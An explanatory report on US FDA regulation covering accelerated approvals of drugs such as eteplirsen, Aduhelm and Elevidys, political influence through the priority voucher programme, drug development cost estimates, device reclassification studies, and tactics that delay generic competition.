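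Regular approvals can also rest on weak evidence. Most adult cancer approvals in the past two decades were regular approvals of new uses that relied on surrogates, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that, across all types of new drugs, approvals since 2017 have most commonly rested on one study.

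### Eteplirsen: very little protein

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Most stop walking by their early teens. Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, helps the cells of about 13% of patients skip a faulty stretch of the gene and make a shortened version of the protein.

Sarepta's main trial had 12 boys. After about three and a half years on the drug, they averaged 0.9% of the normal amount of dystrophin. In a second group of 12, the level rose from 0.16% to 0.44% in 48 weeks. The company argued that the boys in the main trial were walking better than similar boys in old records, but such comparisons are unreliable when the result depends partly on how hard a child tries.

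FDA reviewers thought such a small increase was unlikely to matter. In April 2016 the advisory committee voted 7 to 6 that the evidence did not support accelerated approval. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, disagreed and decided to approve the drug. Ellis Unger, the senior official under her responsible for the drug, appealed her decision to Commissioner Robert Califf, who deferred to Woodcock. The FDA approved eteplirsen that September.

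The firm still had to confirm that the drug helped. More than eight years later, in January 2025, the HHS inspector general reported that the confirmatory trial was delayed. The drug was still on sale, priced at several hundred thousand dollars a year for many patients.

### Aduhelm: a surrogate nobody had voted on

Biogen's Aduhelm removes amyloid, a protein that forms clumps in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The company ran two nearly identical trials with about 1,600 patients each and stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis suggested they would fail. After more data came in, it reported that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. About a third of patients on the high dose had brain swelling, usually without symptoms.

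The FDA's clinical reviewers found the positive trial of Aduhelm persuasive, but its statisticians did not. In November 2020, ten of the agency's 11 advisers said this trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The agency had told them that it was not using amyloid as a surrogate, but in June 2021 it approved Aduhelm because the drug reduced amyloid. Billy Dunn, head of the FDA's neuroscience office, made the decision with the support of the drug centre's leadership. Three advisers resigned after the approval.

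Medicare then largely refused to pay for the drug outside trials, and Biogen dropped it in January 2024 (AJMC, 2025). The confirmatory trial had been due to finish in October 2026 (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2022), but the company ended it early, before it could establish whether the drug worked. The evidence for amyloid as a surrogate has since improved. In a trial of about 1,800 people, a similar drug, Leqembi, slowed decline by 27%, though the difference was again less than half a point. Amyloid may therefore have been a defensible guess, but the FDA made it to rescue the application, after the direct evidence had failed to convince its advisers.

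HHS OIG examined 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three: Aduhelm, eteplirsen and Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. For Aduhelm and eteplirsen, the FDA had considered analyses that the firms had not originally planned. The share of all accelerated approvals that would raise concerns is probably lower than one in eight, because the inspectors deliberately included ten drugs that their interviewees had already criticised.

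### Elevidys: approved twice over staff objections

Elevidys, also made by Sarepta, is a one-time gene therapy for Duchenne that costs $3.2 million. It uses a harmless virus to deliver a gene for "micro-dystrophin", a much-shortened version of the protein dystrophin designed in a laboratory. Patients produce plenty of micro-dystrophin, but it is unclear how much it helps them, because no one is born with it and so there are no natural cases to learn from.

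In the first placebo-controlled trial, 41 boys took a 34-point test of movement. After 48 weeks, those who received the therapy did not do significantly better than those given a placebo. The four- and five-year-olds seemed to benefit, but the older boys did not. The FDA's reviewers leaned towards refusal. In May 2023 the advisory committee backed accelerated approval by 8 votes to 6. In June Peter Marks, the head of the biologics centre, overruled his staff and approved the therapy for boys aged four and five.

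Results from the larger trial came out that October. Among 125 boys, the treated group gained 0.65 points more than the placebo group, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Treated boys did better on some secondary measures, such as the time they took to get up from the floor. Reviewers again recommended against approval. In June 2024 Marks overruled both the reviewers and two senior officials, and extended approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk.

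In the first half of 2025, two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment with Sarepta's therapy. A man in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy also died. In July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta at first refused, then paused them. A week later, the agency let it resume supplying patients who could walk. In November the FDA withdrew approval for patients who could not walk and added its most serious type of warning, about liver damage. By July 2026 sales were falling and the company had replaced its chief executive (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

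Marks had extended approval to patients who could not walk, although no placebo-controlled trial had been completed with them. The patients who died were in this group. Their deaths make the extension look like a wrongful approval, though they do not show whether younger boys benefit.

### Vioxx: good evidence on the wrong question

A drug can also pass ordinary review and still do great harm. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999 on trials that measured pain directly, and the drug did relieve pain. Merck also promoted it as easier on the stomach than older painkillers.

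In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA negotiated with the company over the wording of a warning, which did not reach the label until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, when another trial found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year on the drug and 0.78 on placebo. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck disputed such estimates.

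Ordinary trials before approval would probably have missed this risk. If 1,000 people took the drug for three months and 1,000 took a placebo, those rates would produce about four events in the drug group and two in the placebo group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Demanding stronger proof that Vioxx relieved pain would not have helped either. The FDA needed a large, long safety trial and the power to act quickly on the warning from 2000.

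### Have the new powers worked?

Congress responded in 2007 by letting the FDA order safety studies and label changes, and fine firms that did not comply. Before then the agency could require further studies only in certain cases. Firms had agreed to about 90% of the studies planned between 1990 and 2004 without being required to do them, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Many had not begun by early 2007, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Many drug studies not begun, FDA says*.

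The number of required studies then jumped, but counts of how many firms finished vary widely.

| Reported by | Studies counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* | 85 commitments for drugs approved in 2008 | 26 fulfilled after five years |
| RAPS | Studies dating from 2009 and 2010 | 54% completed after five to six years; 20% not started |
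| Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* | 88 trials for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 | 76 completed by the end of 2023 |

The FDA objected that the second count mixed required studies with voluntary ones and ignored justified delays. The third count shows a much higher completion rate, but only 59 of the 370 drugs in that analysis had a qualifying trial. The sample probably favoured short trials or trials already under way, since 86% had finished even though some were for drugs approved only a year or two earlier. Completion has probably improved, but by less than these figures suggest.

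Finishing studies matters only if it helps the FDA find dangers sooner. A review of 560 drugs found that the overall time to the first safety action did not change significantly after the 2007 law, though some kinds of action came earlier (AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*). Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen complained in Undark's *Approve First, Ask Questions Later* that the power to order studies after approval had partly become a substitute for doing them beforehand.

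In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, although FDA experts had argued against it, partly because there was little safety data. The agency required a safety study of 300 patients, but the firm had enrolled only 21 by autumn 2025, according to *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026). One of the risks the study was meant to assess was liver damage. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused. In April 2026 the agency proposed withdrawing the drug.

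The drug Makena shows why Congress thought it necessary to reform accelerated approval in 2022. In 2019 a trial of about 1,700 women found that Makena did not prevent premature births. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. The 2022 law created a faster withdrawal process, required companies to report on their confirmatory trials every six months, and let the FDA insist that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

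The last power is the most promising. Cancer drugs have reached full approval almost two years earlier when the confirmatory trial had already begun, according to Pink Sheet. Part of that difference may arise because the firms that start trials early have more money and better drugs, but recruiting patients is also much easier before they can get the drug from their own doctors. It is too early to measure the law's effect. In August 2025, 18 of 67 cancer approvals based on trials without a comparison group were still past their deadlines, but some of those approvals predate the law. The law also set up a council to keep decisions consistent. The inspector general asked the FDA to define when the council must advise on a drug, and the agency declined.

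### The patients' case

Waiting harms patients with fatal diseases. A boy with Duchenne who loses the ability to walk during a four-year trial will not get it back if the trial succeeds. Many patients and parents therefore argue that the choice should be theirs, since they understand the alternative better than any regulator. Their argument is consistent with the approval rule, which requires much less proof for a drug that treats a deadly disease. Accelerated approval has also brought effective drugs to patients sooner. Besides the HIV drugs, these include imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia, and pembrolizumab, for melanoma and lung cancer.

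But Naci and colleagues note that while some people with advanced cancer accept uncertainty, many strongly want to know that a drug will help them live longer. Approving a drug on weak evidence makes that harder to find out, because few people will join a trial and risk getting a placebo once they can buy the drug. Patients could instead take unapproved drugs outside the trials, as AIDS patients did with ddI. This gives them access without the FDA telling everyone else that the drug works. However, small firms often can't afford to supply a drug widely before they can sell it, and insurers seldom pay for it.

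Some treatment choices are also permanent. A boy treated with Elevidys develops antibodies to the virus that carries the gene, and these antibodies will probably prevent him from later receiving a better gene therapy that uses a similar virus.

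## Can political leaders bend FDA decisions?

Janet Woodcock and Peter Marks were career officials using the powers of their jobs when they approved the Duchenne drugs over their reviewers' objections. Politicians can also overrule the FDA's scientists, and they can often get the decision they want without signing an order.

### Who can overrule a reviewer?

Congress gave the power to approve drugs to the health secretary, a member of the president's cabinet. The secretary delegates it to the FDA commissioner, who delegates it to the agency's centres. The head of a review division signs most approvals, and the head of the office above it signs those for wholly new drugs. Their centre director can overrule them, the commissioner can overrule the centre director, and the secretary can overrule the commissioner. The statute doesn't name the president, but he can dismiss the secretary and the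 commissioner.

Political appointees have nearly always left approvals to the review scientists and their immediate supervisors, according to the Associated Press. This is a custom, so a secretary who departs from it isn't necessarily breaking the law.

Much political direction of the FDA is legitimate. Elected leaders may decide which diseases deserve the fastest reviews, how much money the agency should ask for, and how to read a vague statute. They also have a fair claim to influence how much risk the public should bear, because weighing a drug's benefits against its harms is partly a matter of values. But how likely the drug is to work is a question of evidence, and leaders interfere when they change the FDA's answer to it or make the agency decide on grounds the law doesn't allow. Courts can strike down a decision if the government's stated reasons don't fit the evidence, but they need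 a written decision to examine.

### Plan B and hydroxychloroquine

On 7 December 2011 Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius ordered the FDA to keep the age limit on Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive pill that women aged 17 and over could buy without a prescription. No health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA on a drug approval before. The pill's maker, Teva, had applied to remove the limit. FDA reviewers had concluded that younger teenagers could use the pill safely without a doctor, and Commissioner Margaret Hamburg agreed. Sebelius argued that about 10% of girls can become pregnant by the age of 11, and that Teva's studies had not covered girls that young. President Obama supported her but said he had not been involved.

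In April 2013 Edward Korman, a federal judge in New York, ruled that Sebelius's decision was "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". He inferred the motive largely from the weakness of her reasons. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal, and the FDA approved the pill for all ages on 20 June 2013, 18 months after she had blocked it. The court could correct her because she had put her order and her reasons in writing.

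President Trump began promoting the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a Covid treatment on 19 March 2020. On 28 March the FDA authorised hospitals to give it, and the related drug chloroquine, to Covid patients who could not join a trial. The evidence was mostly laboratory work and anecdotal reports. Nobody formally overruled the FDA, but Rick Bright, the federal official who had requested the authorisation, later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees in the health department had pressed for much wider access. In a large British trial, whose results were announced on 5 June, 25.7% of patients on hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those on usual care. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June because the drugs were unlikely to work and could disturb the heart's rhythm.

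Trump promoted the drug publicly, but the evidence of private pressure comes mainly from Bright's account. The authorisation was probably lawful whether or not there was such pressure, since an emergency product only has to meet the standard that it "may be effective". A low standard of proof leaves more room for political pressure, because weak evidence can justify either authorising a drug or refusing it.

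### Vouchers for national priorities

In June 2025 Commissioner Marty Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher and promised recipients a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five priorities that could qualify a product: addressing a public health crisis, offering an innovative treatment, meeting a large unmet need, manufacturing in America, and improving affordability. A firm could not sell its voucher and could use it for only one application. The FDA promised to keep its standards for safety and effectiveness.

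The promised one to two months covered only the review itself. FDA slides show that before the review, the firm has about 60 days to submit material and checking the file takes two to three weeks, so the whole process takes three and a half to four and a half months. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, found that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the FDA announced the vouchers (CSPI 2026). One of those drugs was approved three days after its voucher, so the voucher can hardly have made a difference. Without that drug, the average is 119 days.

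Firms applied with a 350-word statement, or FDA officials nominated a drug themselves. The pilot was meant to cover no more than five drugs, but the agency awarded 22 vouchers between October 2025 and May 2026. It had awarded 15 when Makary approved the first version of the programme's rules on 5 December 2025. FDA's *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), the revised version, gave the deputy chief medical officer the job of choosing recipients. The officer had to record a reason for each choice but did not have to compare candidates. A council made up mostly of senior leaders then voted on whether to recommend approval. The centre director could reject its advice and had to explain the decision in writing. Makary chaired the council but had no vote on approvals.

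*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs by November 2026. They included Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill orforglipron, a higher dose of semaglutide, the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss, and an antibiotic made in the United States. The programme brought approval forward by eight months or more for several of the drugs, and that extra time on the market can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the maker of a bestseller.

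### What is known about political favours?

Representative Frank Pallone and Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Makary that the vouchers were a "lucrative gift" for firms that Trump favoured, according to Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026). The evidence for this and related charges varies in strength.

| What happened, or reportedly happened | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Trump told the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and it awarded three six days later | Documented: his executive order of 18 April 2026 and the FDA's announcement |
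| Ten of the 22 vouchers went to firms that had made deals with the White House on drug prices | Documented: count by CSPI |
| The FDA gave no public reason for 13 of the 22 choices | Documented: search of press releases and podcasts by CSPI |
| Staff rushed to vet vouchers for Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk before Trump's news conference on their price cuts | Alleged: several unnamed people, Associated Press |
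| Drug centre head George Tidmarsh, and then deputy commissioner Sara Brenner, declined to sign approvals because of legal doubts | Alleged: several unnamed people, Associated Press |
| A senior official told reviewers of Lilly's pill that they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound | Alleged: one unnamed person, Associated Press |

The order on psychedelics is the clearest case of presidential direction and one of the easier ones to defend. Trump issued it publicly, it applied to drugs that the FDA had already judged promising, and drugs with a voucher still had to go through review.

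Rewarding price cuts is harder to justify, because the FDA accepts that it has no legal power over prices. Dan Troy, the agency's chief lawyer under George W. Bush, would not call the affordability criterion plainly illegal but told Axios that it was "in tension" with how the FDA had always worked. The count of ten vouchers suggests that firms got their places in exchange for price cuts, but it doesn't prove it. The White House bargained mainly with large companies, which also have many of the strongest drugs nearing approval. A better test would compare similar drugs from firms with and without deals.

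Critics also thought the reviews were too short. Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim told the Associated Press that a review of one to two months had no scientific precedent. The FDA had cleared Covid vaccines in about three weeks, but only by putting other work aside. Its drug centre then lost a fifth of its staff in the year to January 2026, and one division reportedly had to work only on one voucher drug. Lilly wanted the FDA to cut its 60-day check of the file to one week, and they settled on two weeks.

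CSPI cites a finding that drugs approved through earlier fast-track programmes had a 38% higher rate of later safety changes to their labels. This may be because such drugs are often approved after smaller trials, rather than because their review was hurried. There is also some evidence that the FDA did not rush every voucher drug to approval. In January 2026 Reuters reported that officials had delayed two of them, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death.

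In the most disputed case, a political appointee was reportedly more cautious than the staff. The FDA was due to decide by 21 April 2026 whether to approve Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield for a new group of patients. It missed that date, and the news outlet STAT reported that Tracy Beth Høeg, the acting head of the drug centre, had overturned a staff decision to approve the new use. Sanofi asked to leave the voucher programme. Høeg lost her job in May, and the FDA approved the new use in June, according to Fierce Pharma's *Sanofi, once on FDA course for speedy approval, gains late expansion*.

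The missed date and the later approval are documented, but the account of Høeg's role comes from unnamed sources. If it is true, she used the same power over her staff that Woodcock and Marks had used. Her doubts may have been scientific, since the main trial measured a surrogate endpoint, a by-product of insulin production. A disagreement isn't political just because one side is a political appointee. But Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the drug centre in 2025, believed that the separation between appointees and review decisions had not been maintained (Sutter, 2026, *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*).

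### A quiet suspension

The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. On 12 November Reuters reported, from internal documents and unnamed sources, that the agency had shelved the programme and the council had stopped work. FDA leaders had told companies that they could still apply but their applications would not advance. Career scientists were again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still waiting. A health department spokesperson said that the pilot was continuing and that the FDA was studying comments from a public hearing in June. Rich Danker, a former assistant secretary at the department, said it was being quietly phased out (Kuntz 2026, *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*). Troy had warned in January that a programme based on a press release, with no law or regulation behind it, could disappear as easily as it was created.

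The FDA also appears to have paused publishing its rejection letters, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). These letters let outsiders check whether a refusal rests on the data. Without them, the public depends on the company's account. When FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases, they found that the releases mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons for refusal, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

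For years the FDA treated the letters as confidential. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of them, and in September it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones promptly. It stopped in April 2026, after a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned for tighter protection of trade secrets. The health department confirmed the pause in July, and days later the FDA posted 14 letters (Fierce Biotech). One lawyer argued that publication broke the agency's own regulations. Makary had asked Congress to authorise publication explicitly, but he left before the law changed. The trade-secret dispute is enough to explain the stops and starts, and there is no evidence that anyone halted publication to hide political interference.

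### Three leaders in seven months

Makary resigned in May 2026, after reports that Trump planned to fire him. He had reportedly angered the president by hesitating to approve new fruit-flavoured vaping products (Fierce Biotech's *Makary’s FDA reforms ‘continue to move forward’ despite leadership turmoil*). If so, Trump could use the threat of dismissal to press for a particular decision without overruling anyone, and a court would have no written order to review. But the reports rely on unnamed sources, and Makary's tenure had been turbulent for other reasons.

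Kyle Diamantas, who ran the FDA's food division, became acting commissioner. Trump nominated Heidi Overton for the permanent post, but the White House withdrew her nomination in November, shortly before a scheduled vote by the Senate health committee. On 30 November Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that Sara Brenner would replace Diamantas, who was leaving the agency. Brenner, who reportedly declined to sign voucher approvals, had been acting commissioner before. Some analysts now expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). An acting commissioner can serve without Senate confirmation, so senators lose the chance to question the person before they take the job.

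### The case for political control

If reviewers are too cautious because they fear blame, somebody has to be able to push back. Elected leaders have the best claim to do it, because voters can remove a president but not an FDA division head. Federal law gives the commissioner broad freedom to reorganise drug reviews, as even Troy, who doubted that the vouchers would last, told the Associated Press. Drug executives applauded the voucher programme when Makary announced it. Patients gain from earlier approval of a good drug, whatever the politicians' motives.

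The gain was probably smaller than the promised timetable suggests. At least nine of the 22 drugs were already in another expedited or special FDA programme. Some applications were for new uses of existing drugs, and Ryan Conrad, a former FDA official, told Axios that these would probably not have taken ten months anyway. The pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, one of the most important drugs approved, never went before the council and took about as long as other breakthrough cancer drugs. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the programme "the worst of both worlds" because it risked political influence for perhaps little practical benefit.

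Democratic control is a good argument for public instructions that apply to every firm, such as accepting weaker evidence for drugs that treat deadlier diseases or paying for more reviewers. But it poorly supports letting appointees decide on individual products, often without giving a reason, because voters can't hold leaders to account for unexplained choices.

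## Does the approval process protect established firms and raise prices?

The cost of approval may protect established firms even when they have no influence over the FDA's decisions. If small firms can't afford the trials, they will sell their drugs to larger companies or never develop them. Patients may then have fewer products to choose from and pay higher prices.

### Why approval weighs more on small firms

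Much of the cost of approval is the same however well a drug sells. If the trials cost $200 million, that is 2% of lifetime sales for a drug that brings in $10 billion, but 40% for one that brings in $500 million.

Small firms also seem to pay more for the same amount of testing. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, calculated what firms spend on research for each month a patient is in a trial. The smallest fifth of firms spent about $11,400 and the largest fifth about $6,300. Small firms may spend more partly because they test different kinds of drugs.

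A large company can pay for trials out of its sales, but a firm with nothing on the market has to raise the money from investors, who often want a higher return for the risk. If investors want 10.5% a year, $100 million spent eight years before a drug goes on sale has to bring in about $222 million. If they want 15%, it has to bring in about $306 million. A long wait therefore hurts firms that pay more for capital more than it hurts other firms. The FDA's application fee of $4.3 million is small by comparison.

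### How much does a new drug cost?

*Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) gives the most widely cited estimate of drug research and development costs. It draws on a survey of ten multinational firms about 106 drugs that entered human trials between 1995 and 2007. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) instead uses companies' public financial reports, which had usable figures for 63 of the 355 drugs the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018. Mulcahy and colleagues applied their estimates of monthly costs to 38 drugs approved in 2019.

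| Study | Mean cost per approved drug | Median | Prices of |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | $2.56 billion | Not estimated | 2013 |
| Wouters and colleagues | $1.56 billion | $1.14 billion | 2018 |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | $1.31 billion | $0.71 billion | 2019 |

All three totals include the cost of failed drugs. In the survey by DiMasi and colleagues, the average drug that entered human trials cost $114 million to test, but only 11.8% of such drugs won approval. Firms therefore spent $114 million ÷ 0.118, or about $965 million, on trials for each approved drug. Laboratory and animal work brought spending to $1.4 billion. The other $1.2 billion of the survey's $2.6 billion total is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while their money was tied up.

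The estimates differ partly because the studies covered different firms. DiMasi and colleagues studied large companies, which tend to run more expensive trials, while most of the drugs with publicly reported costs came from smaller ones. Wouters and colleagues also assumed that 13.8% of drugs succeed. When they used lower success rates from older studies, their mean rose to about $2 billion.

Early laboratory work makes an even bigger difference to the estimates. Many firms don't assign this spending to particular drugs, so their public reports probably understate it. DiMasi and colleagues attributed about 43% of the total cost to work before human trials. When Wouters and colleagues applied that share to all their drugs, their mean rose to $2.6 billion, close to DiMasi's estimate of $2.8 billion in 2018 prices. But for the 19 drugs with direct figures, the typical share was only about 10%.

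A few drugs that were very expensive to develop also raise the averages. Leaving out two of the 38 drugs cut Mulcahy and colleagues' mean by about a quarter, so the median is a better guide to the typical drug. Outsiders can't check the survey data behind the highest estimate because the firms supplied them in confidence. The research centre that ran the survey receives industry grants, although it took no outside money for this study. A typical cost of around $1 billion is more plausible than the $2.6 billion that companies often cite, though large firms may well spend more.

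### How much of the cost is due to the FDA?

None of these studies separates the cost of the FDA's rules from the cost of finding out whether a drug works. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) reports that human trials make up 50–58% of the total cost in the few studies that break it down. Most of the rest pays for discovery and early testing, much of which firms would have to do under any system.

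Firms would also run some of the human trials if there were no FDA. Philipson and Sun (2007) point out in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* that the threat of lawsuits already gives manufacturers a strong reason to make safe drugs. But nobody knows how much testing firms would do if it weren't required.

If firms could sell any drug that was ready to enter phase 3, they would spend about $285 million on trials for each drug they sold, instead of $965 million, based on figures from DiMasi and colleagues. But much of the saving would come from selling drugs that now fail in phase 3 or never win approval for some other reason, which would make up 44% of the drugs sold.

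Approval costs can raise drug prices by reducing the number of competitors, but they don't raise prices directly. Once a firm has paid for its trials, it will charge whatever earns the most, whether the trials cost $100 million or $1 billion. Brand-name drugs cost more than twice as much in the United States as in other countries, according to Mulcahy and colleagues. Other rich countries also require trials, so approval costs explain little of that difference.

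### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for devices

Medical devices provide a more direct test because the FDA has moved some of them to lighter regulation. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk, with Class III the riskiest. Makers of Class III devices usually need clinical evidence and the FDA's approval before selling them. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show only that a product is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. Makers of most Class I devices have to do little more than register the factory. In a survey of mostly young companies, FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

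Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 types of device that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses. He also studied a larger group that it moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998. For each group, he compared the change after the move with the change in similar devices that stayed where they were. He used three comparison groups:

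- **Matched devices**, which had similar numbers of patents, new firms or injuries in the previous five years. Rogers prefers this comparison.
- **Devices for similar ailments**, with similar risks.
- **Devices reclassified later**, after the period he studied, which the FDA eventually judged suitable for the same change.

The table shows yearly averages for each type of device, using the matched comparison.

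| Outcome | Class III to II: before | Change | Class II to I: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4* |
| Firms patenting for the first time | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | No data | No data |
| Firms submitting a device for the first time | 0.07 | +0.42 | No data | No data |
| Price of related medical procedures | | +6%* | | −27% |
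| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9* | 0.21 | −0.4* |

*\* Could be due to chance at the usual 5% threshold.*

The move from Class III to Class II more than doubled patents, and the other two comparisons showed even bigger increases. Firms with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their submissions by about 850%, while the most experienced increased theirs by about 50%. The 850% increase starts from a low base, but one would expect this pattern if the old rules had favoured established firms. Only one of 20 new spinal-implant makers that Rogers checked was a subsidiary of another company.

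The FDA's handling of contact lenses also protected the companies already selling them. An advisory panel noted in 1993 that the key data supporting lighter regulation were in manufacturers' applications, which the agency could not use publicly. The FDA took about ten years to announce the change.

The evidence on prices is weaker. Rogers had insurance data for only 15 of the device types moved to Class I, with two years of prices from before the change. The data cover whole procedures, so he could not see what hospitals paid for the devices. He reports that prices fell 32%, but that figure is a change in logarithms, equivalent to a fall of about 27%. The estimated fall was only about 13% when professional coders, rather than the AI model he preferred, matched devices to procedures.

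### Did lighter rules make devices safer?

Rogers concludes that severe injuries fell after the FDA moved devices to Class I. He attributes the decline to manufacturers' greater exposure to lawsuits. In the 1990s, Class II clearance protected many manufacturers from liability, and a move to Class I removed that protection. Safety improved more at large firms, which have more to lose in court than small firms that can declare bankruptcy. The FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015. These devices had little legal protection to lose, and their safety record did not change.

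The conclusion about severe injuries is too reassuring for devices moved from Class III. In Rogers's preferred comparison, hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each type of device, and this rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The other two comparisons show increases of similar size, but these estimates are less certain. Hospitalisations may have risen because more people used the devices, but Rogers had too little data on their use to check.

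The economist Matthew Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, written on an earlier draft, identifies a problem with the apparent improvement in Class I. The FDA's injury database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many of the devices moved class. Reported hospitalisations in the table can't have fallen by 1.8 a year, because they started at 0.14. The estimate means that they rose much less than in the comparison group, and the new reports may have affected the two groups differently.

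Rogers has since replied that injury reports from other sources also fell, which is his best answer. The 2015 devices are less useful as evidence, because the database did not expand in the same way that year. He also found that recalls eventually fell by about half, but his recall data begin in 2000, after the change.

Fiedler also doubted that the study could show whether patients and firms were better off overall. Rogers estimated the value of the extra innovation partly from the stock market value of patents, which is a rough guide to profit and leaves out some research costs. Fiedler thought the results for Class III were unlikely to apply to other devices in that class, because the devices the FDA had chosen to reclassify had unusual risk profiles.

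Rogers accepts that his estimates concern established devices. He calculates that moving a type of device out of Class III is likely to make it less safe if it has been in use for less than 30 years, although that threshold is a rough estimate. The study is good evidence that heavy review of familiar products keeps small firms out, but it offers little evidence about new and dangerous devices, whose faults nobody has discovered yet.

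### Colchicine: a monopoly on an old drug

Doctors had long used colchicine to treat gout, and several firms sold it cheaply, although the FDA had never approved it as a stand-alone drug. In 2006 the agency began a campaign to remove unapproved drugs from the market, mainly to protect patients from unsafe ones. *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs*, a review of drug policy, describes how the campaign gave firms a reason to test old drugs, because the first to win approval could gain exclusive rights to sell its version.

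In 2009, the FDA approved Colcrys, one company's brand of colchicine. The company then sued to get other versions off the market and raised the price from $0.09 to $4.85 a pill, according to a study by Kesselheim and Solomon summarised in *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* They estimated that the price increase could cost insurance programmes an extra $50 million a year.

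The FDA also banned five unapproved brands of colchicine. In *Colchicine brand switching in FMF patients*, Jagger and McGonagle (2013) report that the sudden switch caused a "therapeutic crisis" for Americans with familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease that colchicine helps control.

Patients did benefit from the company's trial, which showed that a low dose relieved gout attacks about as well as the traditional high dose, with fewer side effects. But the arrangement was an expensive way to fund a trial of a drug already in wide use. Most of the harm came from combining two policies. The FDA removed the competitors, and the law rewarded the remaining firm with exclusivity.

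### Petitions against generics

Brand-name firms can also use the FDA's procedures to delay competitors. Anyone may file a citizen petition, which asks the agency to take or refrain from an action. A firm that is about to lose its monopoly can petition the FDA to demand more tests from generic manufacturers. Even a weak petition may be worth filing if it delays a rival by a few months.

In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, accused the drug company ViroPharma of using petitions to delay generic versions of Vancocin, an antibiotic for a dangerous intestinal infection. It said the company had made 43 filings with the FDA and brought three lawsuits between 2006 and 2012. ViroPharma argued that generic firms should have to run trials in patients, because the drug acts in the gut and laboratory tests could not show that a copy would work. The FDA rejected its petition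 in April 2012 and approved generic versions the same day. The courts later dismissed the commission's case because the conduct had ended years earlier, so they never decided whether the petitioning was illegal.

Congress had already tried to stop such delays. Since 2007 it has barred the FDA from delaying a generic because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health, and since 2012 it has given the agency 150 days to respond. The legal scholars Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found that the FDA rejected 92% of the petitions covered by this rule between 2011 and 2015. This suggests that most of the petitions had little merit, but it doesn't show whether most of them delayed a generic.

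### What is easier generic entry worth?

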